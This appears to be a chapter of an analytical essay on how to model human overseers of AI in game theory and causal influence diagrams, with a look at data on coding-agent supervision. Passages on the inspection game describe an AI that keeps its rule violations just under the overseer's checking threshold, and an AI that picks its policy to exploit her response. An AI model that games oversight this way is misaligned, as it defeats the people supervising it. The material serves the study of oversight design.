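In a model of oversight, the counterpart of θ(λ) is a function that gives the human's policy for each AI policy. The mechanism nodes of Hammond and colleagues can represent this function. In the inspection game, it gives "never check" if the violation rate is below 0.1 and "always check" if it is above. A modeller could estimate the function only from overseers who knew how often the AI violated the rules.

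### A probability for someone who reasons

Some decision theorists accept that an opponent may be strategic but still assign probabilities to her actions. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explore what follows for game theory if probabilities express someone's degree of belief. A player can then form beliefs about what the other will do and choose the action with the highest expected utility, without first solving for an equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey argue that this view separates how people should play from how they do play, two questions that game theorists often confuse.

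Under this approach, an AI that is unsure how often the overseer checks can decide whether to violate using only the average checking rate it expects. If it thinks she is equally likely to check 30% of tasks or none, it expects a check with probability 0.15 and violates.

Kadane and Larkey also find that the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more under the subjective view than in conventional game theory. In the inspection game, for example, the overseer cannot change her rate in response to what she finds if the AI carries out only one task. If there are many tasks, she can, so the AI needs beliefs about how she will respond as well as about her present rate.

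In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games: Comments on Kadane and Larkey's Paper* (1982), the game theorist John Harsanyi replies that rejecting game theory's solutions ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. For example, an AI that expects a checking rate of 0.3 will comply, so it must believe that the overseer is wasting resources on checks. If she is rational and predicts the AI's compliance, this belief is wrong. Harsanyi adds that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about players who are not completely rational.

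*On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) calls the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but says their differences matter for managers' decisions. In the inspection game, both approaches give the same answer once the AI's belief is 0.2. They differ on whether the modeller should derive that number from the overseer's incentives or may take it from another source, such as records of her past checks.

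Adversarial risk analysis is a later method that builds the opponent's reasoning into the probability. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe how an analyst takes one party's side, models how the opponent decides, and assigns probabilities to whatever she doesn't know about the opponent. She may be unsure what the opponent wants and believes. She may also be unsure whether the opponent seeks an equilibrium, follows a habit or reasons in some other way. They call this second kind of doubt "concept uncertainty".

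Their example is a sealed-bid auction for a rare book, in which Daphne bids against Apollo. She thinks that he expects her to bid a random fraction of what the book is worth to her. Given the distribution she attributes to him, his best bid is 90% of his own value. She puts that value between $140 and $200, with $170 the most likely, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180. If the book is worth $175 to her, her best bid is about $156. (Banks and colleagues give $161.67, but this bid has a lower expected profit under the distribution they state.)

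Daphne has reasoned about what Apollo thinks of her, and he might do the same about her. Each extra step requires the analyst to estimate more utilities and probabilities. One way to organise the steps is level-k thinking. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, and a player at any higher level gives a best response to an opponent one level below. If the overseer starts with a habit of checking 30% of tasks, the inspection game gives:

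| Level | Player | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Check 30% of tasks |
| 1 | AI | Always comply |
| 2 | Human | Never check |
| 3 | AI | Always violate |
| 4 | Human | Check every task |
| 5 | AI | Always comply |

Further levels repeat the last four rows, so the prediction depends on where the modeller stops. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That finding might justify treating the overseer as a level-2 player, who never checks, and predicting that the AI will always violate. This prediction holds only at the start of the game, because an overseer who discovered constant violations would change her policy.

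The modeller can instead assign probabilities to several levels. If he thinks the overseer is at level 0 with probability 0.5, level 2 with probability 0.4 and level 4 with probability 0.1, the chance of a check is 0.15 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.25, so he predicts that the AI will comply. This is more cautious than choosing a single level, but he still enters the probability of a check in advance, and the AI's compliance could change it.

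### Retraining until nothing changes

If the human's behaviour changes after each new AI policy, the designer could keep measuring it and retraining the AI. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this process converges. The paper studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

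They describe a predictive model by its parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ).

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining returns the same model. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data it would produce.

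Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model assigns heads a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Each round of retraining gives θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t.

With μ and ε both 0.2, a model that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At 0.25, it predicts heads with probability 0.75 when X is 1, which is correct. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33. It predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, but its expected squared error is lower because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

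The same difference appears in the inspection game. At the equilibrium, the AI's policy is a best response to the checking rate it produces, so retraining against that rate could leave the policy unchanged. An AI that violates on 9% of tasks and is never checked does better than at the equilibrium, because it takes account of its influence on the overseer. A designer who retrains the AI against the latest checking rate does not train it to exploit that influence, but one who optimises over the whole function from AI policies to checking rates does.

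Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with enough curvature everywhere) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. They measure the response by a number ε such that

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂

for any two sets of parameters. Here W₁ is the smallest average distance that one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A small change in the model can then have only a small effect on the data. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

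The overseer in the inspection game does not meet the condition on the response, because her best checking rate jumps from 0 to 1 as the AI's violation rate passes 0.1. If she adapts fully after each round of retraining, the AI alternates between never violating and always violating.

Real overseers may respond more gradually. Suppose an overseer raises her checking rate by 2 percentage points for each extra point of violations, and retraining lowers the violation rate by 0.3 points for each extra point of checks. If the violation rate starts 1 point above the equilibrium, it falls to 0.6 points below, then rises to 0.36 points above, and continues to swing by smaller amounts towards the equilibrium. If retraining instead lowers violations by 0.6 points for each extra point of checks, each deviation is 1.2 times as large as the previous one, and the rates move away from the equilibrium.

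Slower retraining can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes methods that penalise large jumps between models or combine the results of several earlier rounds. In the second case above, if the designer moves the violation rate only halfway to its new target each round, a deviation of 1 point becomes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1 points in the next round, and the process converges quickly.

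These results require the overseer's response to a given AI policy to stay the same over time. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. But an overseer who has lost trust after one bad month may check an AI more often than she would have checked an identical one before. Her response then depends on history as well as the AI's present policy, so a fixed function from the AI's policy to hers can't represent her.

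### Training the AI and the overseer together

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, treats both sides as learners from the start. At each step, the AI chooses between acting on its own ("play") and deferring ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee". An existing AI policy, which training leaves unchanged, proposes the action. That action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case she can replace it or shut the system down.

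*The Oversight Game* derives its first guarantee for Markov potential games. "Markov" means that the game moves through a series of states, with chances that depend only on the current state and the players' actions. A potential is a single function Φ that tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, the change in that player's expected total reward, V, equals the change in Φ:

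V_i(π_i, π_j) − V_i(π_i′, π_j) = Φ(π_i, π_j) − Φ(π_i′, π_j).

The inspection game has no potential. Initially, the AI complies and the human doesn't check. The AI gains 1 by starting to violate, the human then gains 9 by starting to check, the AI gains 4 by complying again, and the human gains 1 by no longer checking. Both are now back to their original choices, so a potential would have to return to its original value, but the gains add up to 15. In a Markov potential game, by contrast, players who each improve their own policies with suitable learning methods converge to an approximate equilibrium.

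By Theorem 1, if the AI gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the switch can't make the human worse off. The proof splits the human's value into the potential and a remainder that depends only on the AI's policy. If the AI gains, the potential rises. Under the theorem's "ask-burden" assumption, the remainder doesn't fall when the AI asks less, so neither part of the human's value falls.

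The theorem holds the human's policy fixed while comparing two AI policies. This does not undermine its result if she then switches to a policy that is better for her, because the switch can only raise her value further. A switch based on a mistaken belief about the AI could still lower it.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward. Overman and Bayati mostly use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Theorem 2 shows that, among all pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action, the pair with the lowest oversight penalty is an equilibrium, because neither player alone can reduce the penalty without making the pair unsafe. Another theorem limits how much performance on the original task suffers, provided that no single correction reduces performance too much.

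Theorem 2 doesn't say that learning will find the safe pair. Take one state where the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, with a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. The shared reward is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

"Ask" and "oversee" form an equilibrium. "Play" and "trust" form another, because it is pointless to ask a human who always trusts or to oversee an AI that never asks. This second equilibrium is bad, like the inferior pair in the file-deletion game. A larger penalty doesn't remove it, but reduces how often the human must oversee before the AI gains by asking. With a penalty of 50, the human only has to oversee more than 0.2% of the time.

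Overman and Bayati tested the game in two settings. In the first, an AI crossed a grid to reach a goal, using a route it had learned before the experimenters added lava. The simulated human could recognise danger but knew nothing about the goal, so she corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the AI's rate of asking and the human's rate of overseeing both fell from about 50% to 28%. Because both rates started near 50%, the players began far from the bad equilibrium.

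The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tools such as email or payment services and the user's instructions leave something important unclear. One involves giving guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. After training, the AI asked 99.4% of the time in risky states and 3.9% of the time in safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time in risky states and 2.7% of the time in safe ones.

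These experiments show that two programs with the same reward can learn to coordinate. No people took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The simulated human also learned from the same reward used to measure success, whereas a real overseer may care more about her own time or less about rare accidents.

*The Oversight Game* gives two reasons for training two agents instead of a single oversight policy. First, the game is also meant to model when an AI's wish for autonomy is safe, however the AI was trained. Second, the players may have different costs, and then their best policies differ. Neither reason makes two learners necessary in the main experiments, where the players share a reward and one program could in principle choose both actions. The second reason does apply to another grid experiment, where the players had unequal costs. In that experiment,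 the players settled on different intervention rates but still avoided every violation.

If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the guarantee is weaker. A switch to "play" that benefits the AI can then leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the value Overman and Bayati used to train the original route, a κ of 0.1 allows a loss of 40. This is close to the penalty of 50 for entering the lava, so the guarantee is of little use for long tasks unless the players' interests are almost identical.

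### Short periods and small changes

A fixed human policy may be inaccurate even for a short period or a small change in the AI, because people can respond immediately. Lucas makes this his first reply to the defence that economic models are accurate enough in such cases because people usually change their habits slowly. He calls the hope behind that defence "both false and misleading". For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax, people know that their long-term income has hardly changed, so they immediately start spending a larger share of their after-tax income. An overseer might likewise start checking less often on the day she hears that a new AI has passed an audit.

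He also replies that slow responses still matter. Models with fixed parameters roughly predicted the first phase of inflation in his time, but not the worse relationship between inflation and unemployment that followed. In the inspection game, suppose the overseer checks 10% of tasks and reviews her rate only every few weeks. Until she changes it, an AI that always violates gains 0.5 per task, as the fixed model predicts. Once she starts checking every task, the AI loses 4 per task, so one week of full checks cancels the gains from eight earlier weeks. Whether the violations benefit the AI overall depends on how fast each side reacts, which the fixed model leaves out.

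Lucas accepts that models with drifting parameters can forecast well over short periods. Similarly, a record of last month's checks on an AI is a reasonable guide to next week's if the AI stays the same, but a much poorer guide to which of two new AI policies would be better.

The argument from small changes has more support, since Perdomo and colleagues prove their results for cases where small changes in a model have small effects. Whether an overseer meets this condition depends on how she decides. A perfectly rational overseer goes from checking no tasks to checking all of them when the violation rate rises from 9% to 11%. A softmax overseer with β = 1 goes from checking 47.5% of tasks to checking 52.5%, so a modeller who kept her rate fixed would be off by only 5 percentage points.

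However, a small error in the human's checking rate can matter if the rate is near the AI's threshold. At a rate of 0.21, the AI always complies and she loses 0.21 per task. At 0.19, a violation is worth 0.05 to the AI, so it always violates, and she loses 0.19 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.29 per task. Because the AI gains so little, a modeller who looked only at its utility might think the error is harmless.

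Treating the overseer's policy as fixed can also be exactly right when her choices are noisy. With β = 1, she checks about 27% of tasks even if the AI never violates. This is enough to make the AI comply, and because 27% is already her response to a compliant AI, neither of them changes. She loses 0.27 per task to needless checks, compared with a loss of 1 in the equilibrium between rational players. If experience made her choices more precise and β fell to 0.5, she would check only 12% of an always compliant AI's tasks, and the AI would start to violate. In the new equilibrium, the AI violates on about 3% of tasks, and she checks 20% of them and loses about 0.45 per task.

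## A test for choosing between the two models

A fixed checking rate described the noisy overseer in the inspection game correctly because it was already her response to a compliant AI. To know in advance that a fixed rate will be correct, a modeller has to know what the overseer's policy depends on. An ordinary influence diagram doesn't contain that information, because its arrows connect events rather than the rules that determine them.

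### A node for each rule

Hammond and colleagues represent the rules that determine each variable as nodes in the diagram. They begin with a causal game, which is an influence diagram with several agents in which the arrows represent causal links that hold whatever policies the agents choose. They then give each variable one extra parent, its mechanism node. For a decision, this node is the agent's policy, and for a chance or utility node, it is the table of probabilities or payoffs. An arrow from a mechanism node into a policy means that the agent takes that rule into account when choosing the policy.

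The six variables in the factory are the schedule's quality, the inspection result, the report, the command and the two utilities. If both agents give a best response in every situation, including ones that never arise, four arrows lead into the manager's policy, from the mechanisms of the quality, the inspection and her own utility, and from the AI's policy. Three arrows lead into the AI's policy, from the inspection's mechanism, the AI's own utility and the manager's policy, so each policy has an arrow to the other.

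Making the command a chance node removes the four arrows into the manager's rule, so she no longer adapts to anything. The AI still adapts to her because the arrow from her rule to its policy remains.

Mechanism nodes also distinguish changes that agents know about from changes they don't. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a firm sees whether a worker went to university but not whether he is hard-working or lazy, which are equally likely. A job is worth 5 to him, and university costs him 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. In one equilibrium, nobody goes and the firm would reject anyone who did. If someone secretly sends every worker to university, the firm rejects them all and a worker's expected utility is −1.5. If the firm knows about the change, it learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, which raises the expected utility to 3.5. The secret change fixes the worker's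 decision, while the known change fixes his policy, which has an arrow to the firm's policy.

### Responding to consequences

One way to test whether a human is an agent is to change what her commands do and see whether she gives different ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

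The main example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, it chooses left instead.

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for finding the decision nodes:

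1. List the variables and give each a mechanism node.
2. Take every ordered pair of nodes. Hold all the other nodes fixed, vary the first of the pair and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow between them.
3. For each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, make everything downstream of W ignore it. Check whether V's rule still responds to W's mechanism. If it does, W matters for its own sake and not for what it leads to.
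4. Restore W's effects and make everything downstream of V ignore V. Check whether V's rule stops responding. If it does, V's rule was responding because of what V could bring about.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent, and all remaining variables are chance nodes.

The test classifies the mouse's choice as a decision and finding the cheese as a utility. It does not classify the mouse's position as a utility, because the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice was if its position no longer affected whether it found the cheese.

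The human in the off-switch game approves good actions and stops bad ones. If an engineer swapped the wires behind her two buttons and told her, she would swap her choices too, so her command is a decision. If both buttons were disconnected, no change in her payoffs would give her a reason to choose differently.

Kenton and colleagues expect people to pass this test, because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. But the result can depend on how long the test lasts and whom it includes. A thermostat doesn't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, although designers who knew this would have built it differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, an operator who follows a checklist may be a chance node over one night shift. Over a year, her managers can revise the checklist, so her commands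 then come from an agent that includes the managers.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One of these is that every agent gives a best response in every situation, whatever the modeller has changed.

### Responding to the AI's policy

A human who responds to consequences may still have no reason to respond to the AI's policy. Koller and Milch call one policy strategically relevant to another if changing only the first can stop the second from being optimal. They exclude cases where the second policy stops being optimal only because it prescribes poor actions in situations that never arose before the change.

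Their criterion for strategic relevance needs only the graph. To apply it to an AI and a human, the modeller adds the AI's policy as an extra parent of the AI's decision, and treats the human's command and everything she observes before giving it as known. The AI's policy can matter to the human's policy if an open path leads from the extra node to one of her utility nodes downstream of the command. The path may follow arrows in either direction. Where two of the path's arrows point into the same node, the path is open only if that node or something downstream of it is known. Any other node on the path blocks it if known.

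The exception covers what the manager can infer from the AI's behaviour. In the factory example, the AI's policy and the schedule's quality both have arrows to the report. Once the manager has seen the report, she may be able to infer something about the quality from its style, but only if she knows the AI's policy.

| Case | Open path from the AI's policy to the human's utility | Can the AI's policy matter to hers? |
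|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | None, because she knows the action's value and that the AI has waited | No |
| Factory | Through the report she sees, back to the quality and on to her utility | Yes |
| Inspection game | Through a violation she hasn't seen | Yes |
| Chatbot | Through its second decision, which comes after her request | Yes |

The human is an agent in all four cases if the modeller treats her as a player, but her policy can depend on the AI's in only three. An open path shows only that the dependence would exist for some choice of numbers. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their procedure draws an arrow into a decision's mechanism exactly where there is an open path by this criterion, so the modeller can use one mechanised diagram to answer both questions.

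People who don't respond to consequences may still respond to the AI's policy. For example, an operator may react to alarms less often the more the AI raises them, whatever is at stake. Her command would not count as a decision under the test, but a fixed table of her reactions would be wrong for an AI that raised more alarms. Koller and Milch's criterion would not identify this problem, because it applies only to people who choose the best policy for themselves.

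| | Her policy stays the same when the AI's changes | Her policy changes with the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| She responds to consequences | Human in the off-switch game | Factory manager as a player |
| She doesn't respond to consequences | Factory manager with fixed habits | Operator numbed by alarms |

Kenton and colleagues find a similar hidden dependence in the recommender system that is rewarded for predicted clicks. Its designers may have fitted the prediction model to past users' clicks, which already reflect how posts changed people's opinions. If so, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictions, and through them the system's policy. The ordinary diagram doesn't show this dependence, so it could describe either a system that exploits its influence on users or one that doesn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if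 no arrows lead into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. A modeller who draws the human as a chance node and applies such a test therefore assumes that the AI's policy does not affect the human's rule.

### When a chance node is exact

Suppose a modeller wants to compare the AI policies in some set S. Let ρ(π_A) be the policy the human would follow if the AI followed π_A, and let π_H be the fixed rule he gives to a chance node. If she gives a single command, the two models assign the same probability to every outcome for every policy in S if and only if

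ρ(π_A)(h | o) = π_H(h | o)

for every π_A in S, every command h and every observation o that can arise under π_A. This follows because the models share all their other probabilities. When the condition holds, they also give the same expected utilities and rank the AI's policies in the same way. The human need not be rational, so the condition also covers a softmax human whose errors stay the same.

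The last-mover result for the off-switch game is a special case in which one human policy is a best response to every AI policy. If the human follows that policy, an AI policy is optimal exactly when the two policies form an equilibrium, because equilibrium then requires only that the AI's policy be a best response to the human's.

However, the player model may have other equilibria. Suppose the human in the off-switch game plans to stop every action. The AI then gets 0 from waiting and 2 from acting, so it acts. Because the AI never waits, the human's plan doesn't lower her payoff, so it is also a best response. This equilibrium is worth 2, although the two could get 6 if she judged each action on its value. Requiring subgame perfection rules it out, because the human must then also choose well in situations that the AI's policy never brings about. Hammond and colleagues show that the model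 requiring only best responses has extra arrows between mechanisms, because the AI's policy determines which of the human's plans are ever used.

The equivalence can fail if the modeller changes her payoffs, her information or the range of AI policies:

- **Payoffs.** When the engineer swaps the wires and tells the human, waiting is still worth 6. A chance node would go on pressing the old buttons, stopping good actions and approving bad ones, so waiting would be worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4 and the model would recommend acting. The same −4 is correct if nobody tells her.
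- **Information.** Suppose the AI learns the action's value and the human no longer can. If the AI always asks, approval is worth 2 on average and she should approve. If it asks only about bad actions, she should stop them. Her best policy now depends on the AI's, and her old table is useless because she can't see the value it refers to.
- **Range of AI policies.** In the factory, a chance node that follows the inspection is exact if the AI writes every report in the same style. It is wrong if the AI may also write glossy reports for bad schedules only, because a manager who knows that policy stops those schedules even when they pass.

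### A threat and an adversary

Choosing between a chance node and a decision node can also change what a model recommends outside AI. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a state that is equally likely to be strong or weak and tries to deter an attack with an explicit or a vague threat. The state gets 1 if there is no attack, 0 if it is attacked while strong and −1 if it is attacked while weak. The adversary loses 1,000 by attacking a strong state and gains 1 by attacking a weak one. Suppose the adversary gets 0 if it does not attack.

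Vonk and colleagues first draw an adversary's attack on a state as a chance node, without giving probabilities, and then as the adversary's decision. The second version has eight equilibria. In the one they examine, the state makes explicit threats when it is strong and vague ones when it is weak, and the adversary attacks only a weak state, whatever the threat. The state's expected utility is 1 when it makes an explicit threat. But if its allies force it to make one every time, that falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, because the adversary still attacks whenever the state is weak.

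To compare recommendations, suppose a modeller fills in the chance node from records of this equilibrium, and explicit threats now cost the state 0.1.

| Model of the adversary | Always explicit | Always vague | Better threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance node that depends on the threat only | 0.9 | −0.5 | Explicit |
| Chance node that depends on the threat and the state's strength | −0.1 | 0 | Vague |
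| Player who sees the threat and the state's strength | −0.1 | 0 | Vague |
| Player who sees the threat only | 0.9 | 1 | Vague |

In the first row, the modeller has mistaken a sign of strength for a cause of restraint. Adding the missing arrow from strength corrects this, and the chance node then gives the same result as the player model in the third row, where the player moves last and knows everything that affects its payoff. The records alone cannot fill in the second row, because weak states never made explicit threats, but the player model supplies the missing probability from the adversary's payoffs. Vonk and colleagues mention this as a practical advantage of decision nodes, since nobody has to estimate the adversary's responses. The modeller must still know the payoffs and trust the adversary to act on them.

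No fixed table can represent the player in the last row. If the state always makes vague threats, they carry no information, and the adversary's expected payoff from attacking is 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1 = −499.5. The adversary therefore holds back after the same vague threat that used to lead to an attack.

In another version, the state chooses whether to commit to retaliation or to bluff. If the adversary attacks a committed state, both lose 1,000. If it attacks a bluffing state, the state loses 1 and the adversary gains 1. Without an attack, a committed state gets 1 and a bluffing state gets 0. With a fixed 10% chance of attack, commitment is worth −99.1 and bluffing −0.1, so the state should bluff. Commitment is better only if the chance is below 0.1%. But an adversary that sees whether the state has committed will attack only a bluffing state, because it loses just 1 by holding back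 from a committed one. Commitment is then worth 1 and bluffing −1, so the state should commit. Commitment would also be the better choice if the attack were modelled as a chance node with an arrow from the state's choice.

If the state and the adversary choose at the same time, there are two equilibria without randomisation. In one, the state commits and the adversary holds back, and in the other, the state bluffs and the adversary attacks. The player model then doesn't lead to a single recommendation unless the modeller adds a reason to expect one of them.

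### A human who knows the policy first

A human may read an AI's policy before the AI acts, for instance in its code or in a report on its tests. The modeller can then draw the AI's choice of policy as a decision with an arrow to the human's command. The command may be a chance node with a separate set of responses for each policy. The modeller should draw the choice of policy this way only if the human can see the policy. Kenton and colleagues note that an earlier paper caused confusion by drawing a policy as though it were an ordinary variable.

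If the human reads the AI's policy, the AI has a reason to choose that policy for its effect on her, as the AI in the inspection game did when it kept its violations just below her threshold. In the file-deletion game, her reading the policy helps both sides. When she sees that the AI has adopted the policy of running legacy code and asking about modern code, she approves only on version 2.0, which raises the payoff from 0.75, where the pair had been stuck, to 1.75.

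The discovery procedure can miss this kind of influence. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the first agent's action affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's action affects both utilities. The first agent's policy can affect its own utility by changing the second's policy. But they assume each agent takes the others' policies as given, so the procedure labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. They leave open which agents learn to use such influence.

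A human who can only predict the AI's policy may predict it wrongly. Suppose the factory's AI writes glossy reports only for bad schedules. The manager recognises this policy with probability r and otherwise follows the inspection. Her expected utility is 4 + r and the AI's is 0.6 − 0.1r, so any chance of recognition gives the AI a reason to avoid the policy. Modelling the manager as a chance node that always follows the inspection would leave out this reason.

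Several people may also know different things about the same AI. Earlier theory covered changes that either every agent or no agent knew about before choosing a policy. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend it to changes that only some agents know about. They build every change from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. If a safety team has read about an update and the operator hasn't, a modeller can keep the operator's old policy while letting the team's policy adapt.

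### Experiments on a person

The strongest practical objection to the discovery procedure is that nobody can directly set a person's policy. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and change every variable, including every mechanism. For the mouse, the experimenter keeps a change in place over many trials until the mouse's behaviour settles, and only infinitely many trials would measure its policy exactly. The factory has 12 nodes, including mechanisms, so the full procedure would test 132 ordered pairs, each with many settings of the other ten nodes.

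Even one of these tests would take a long time. To find out whether the manager's policy depends on the AI's, the modeller has to run one AI policy until her habits settle, then do the same with another. Suppose that after a failed inspection and a glossy report, she continues 50% of the time under the first policy and 40% under the second. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, he would need about 385 such decisions under each policy. Only 40% of schedules fail the inspection, so even an AI that always wrote glossy reports would have to produce about 960 schedules in each period. The manager may also change for other reasons during the test, and returning to the first AI policy won't make her forget the second.

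A modeller who only wants to choose between a chance node and a player can avoid much of this work. The arrow that matters most runs from the AI's policy to the human's, and he can look for it with Koller and Milch's criterion if he knows what the human sees and what affects her utility. Kenton and colleagues also allow thought experiments, and point out that it is easy to tell people about new consequences. But an operator who says she would react to every alarm may still start ignoring them, so the modeller needs to observe her under more than one AI policy.

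Even with perfect experiments, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent when the human and the AI have the same utility, as in the assistance games. They believe that it still finds the right arrows between the policies, but the modeller has to specify that one decision-maker is the overseer and the other is the system she oversees.

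## What human supervisors do when the system changes

Experiments on an overseer's policy are slow, but many people already supervise AI systems at work, and companies and researchers have begun to analyse records of this supervision. They could support three different claims about people. Suppose the AI in the inspection game starts to break the rules on 15% of tasks instead of 5%.

- The overseer responds to the system if the change leads her to check more, for example 25% of tasks instead of 20%.
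- She responds optimally if she goes from checking nothing to checking everything, because her threshold is a violation rate of 10%.
- She anticipates the system's policy if she raises her rate before finding any of the extra violations, perhaps because she has read a test report on the new AI.

The three claims don't imply one another. For example, the supervisor might expect the extra violations and still check too few tasks. A change in her checking rate doesn't prove any of them on its own, since she may just be tired.

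### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Much of the recent data comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve each action. Users could also have it approve actions automatically, and could interrupt it while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models in other software. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets both increases as a change in users' strategy.

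The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and those who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early. Suppose that cautious users approve everything in 10% of their sessions, confident users do so in 50%, and neither group changes its behaviour. If a quarter of new users are confident, the average is 20%. If all the confident users stay but only one in nine of the cautious users does, three-quarters of the remaining users are confident and the average rises to 40%. That is a large difference in retention, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise.

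Anthropic mentions that some users may also have known from the start how much freedom they wanted to give the agent, and only later found the setting. Interruptions may also have risen partly because users who approve everything automatically have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each action can simply refuse.

Independent data show a steadier pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the coding with the agent, and the rate was stable over eight months. In that time, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%. These developers were early adopters, and because new ones kept joining the dataset,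 the stable average doesn't prove that each person's habits stayed the same.

Interruptions were also only a small part of the supervision. For about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with two other tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in those sessions also managed the agent throughout. A model in which the human can only approve or stop the agent would leave out most of this supervision.

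### Fewer interventions or a different policy

If people respond to a system's reliability, they should supervise a better system less. Anthropic has some evidence of this from its engineers. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

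A human with a fixed policy could produce the same figures. Suppose the engineers step in after 60% of the agent's mistakes. If the agent makes 9 mistakes per session, they intervene 5.4 times, and if it makes 5.5, they intervene 3.3 times. A chance node with an arrow from mistakes to interventions would predict this fall in interventions exactly. To show that the policy had changed, Anthropic would need to show that the engineers stepped in after a different share of mistakes. The engineers also gained experience over those months and may have chosen different tasks.

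Baumann and colleagues provide a rough comparison between levels of reliability. They used a program to look for security flaws in the code that developers kept. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when the human and the agent had both contributed. Developers interrupted and pushed back at similar rates in both cases. They kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when both contributed, which Baumann and colleagues say could mean either that the code was better targeted or that developers scrutinized it less.

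An overseer who knew the flaw rates and responded to them would probably have pushed back more where flaws were more common. But the users may never have seen the flaws that the program found, so the comparison is consistent with people who respond to what they notice and with people who don't respond at all.

### Differences between people

Supervision varies widely between people, so a change in who uses a system can look like a change in how people respond to it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Each prompt led to about five agent actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert.

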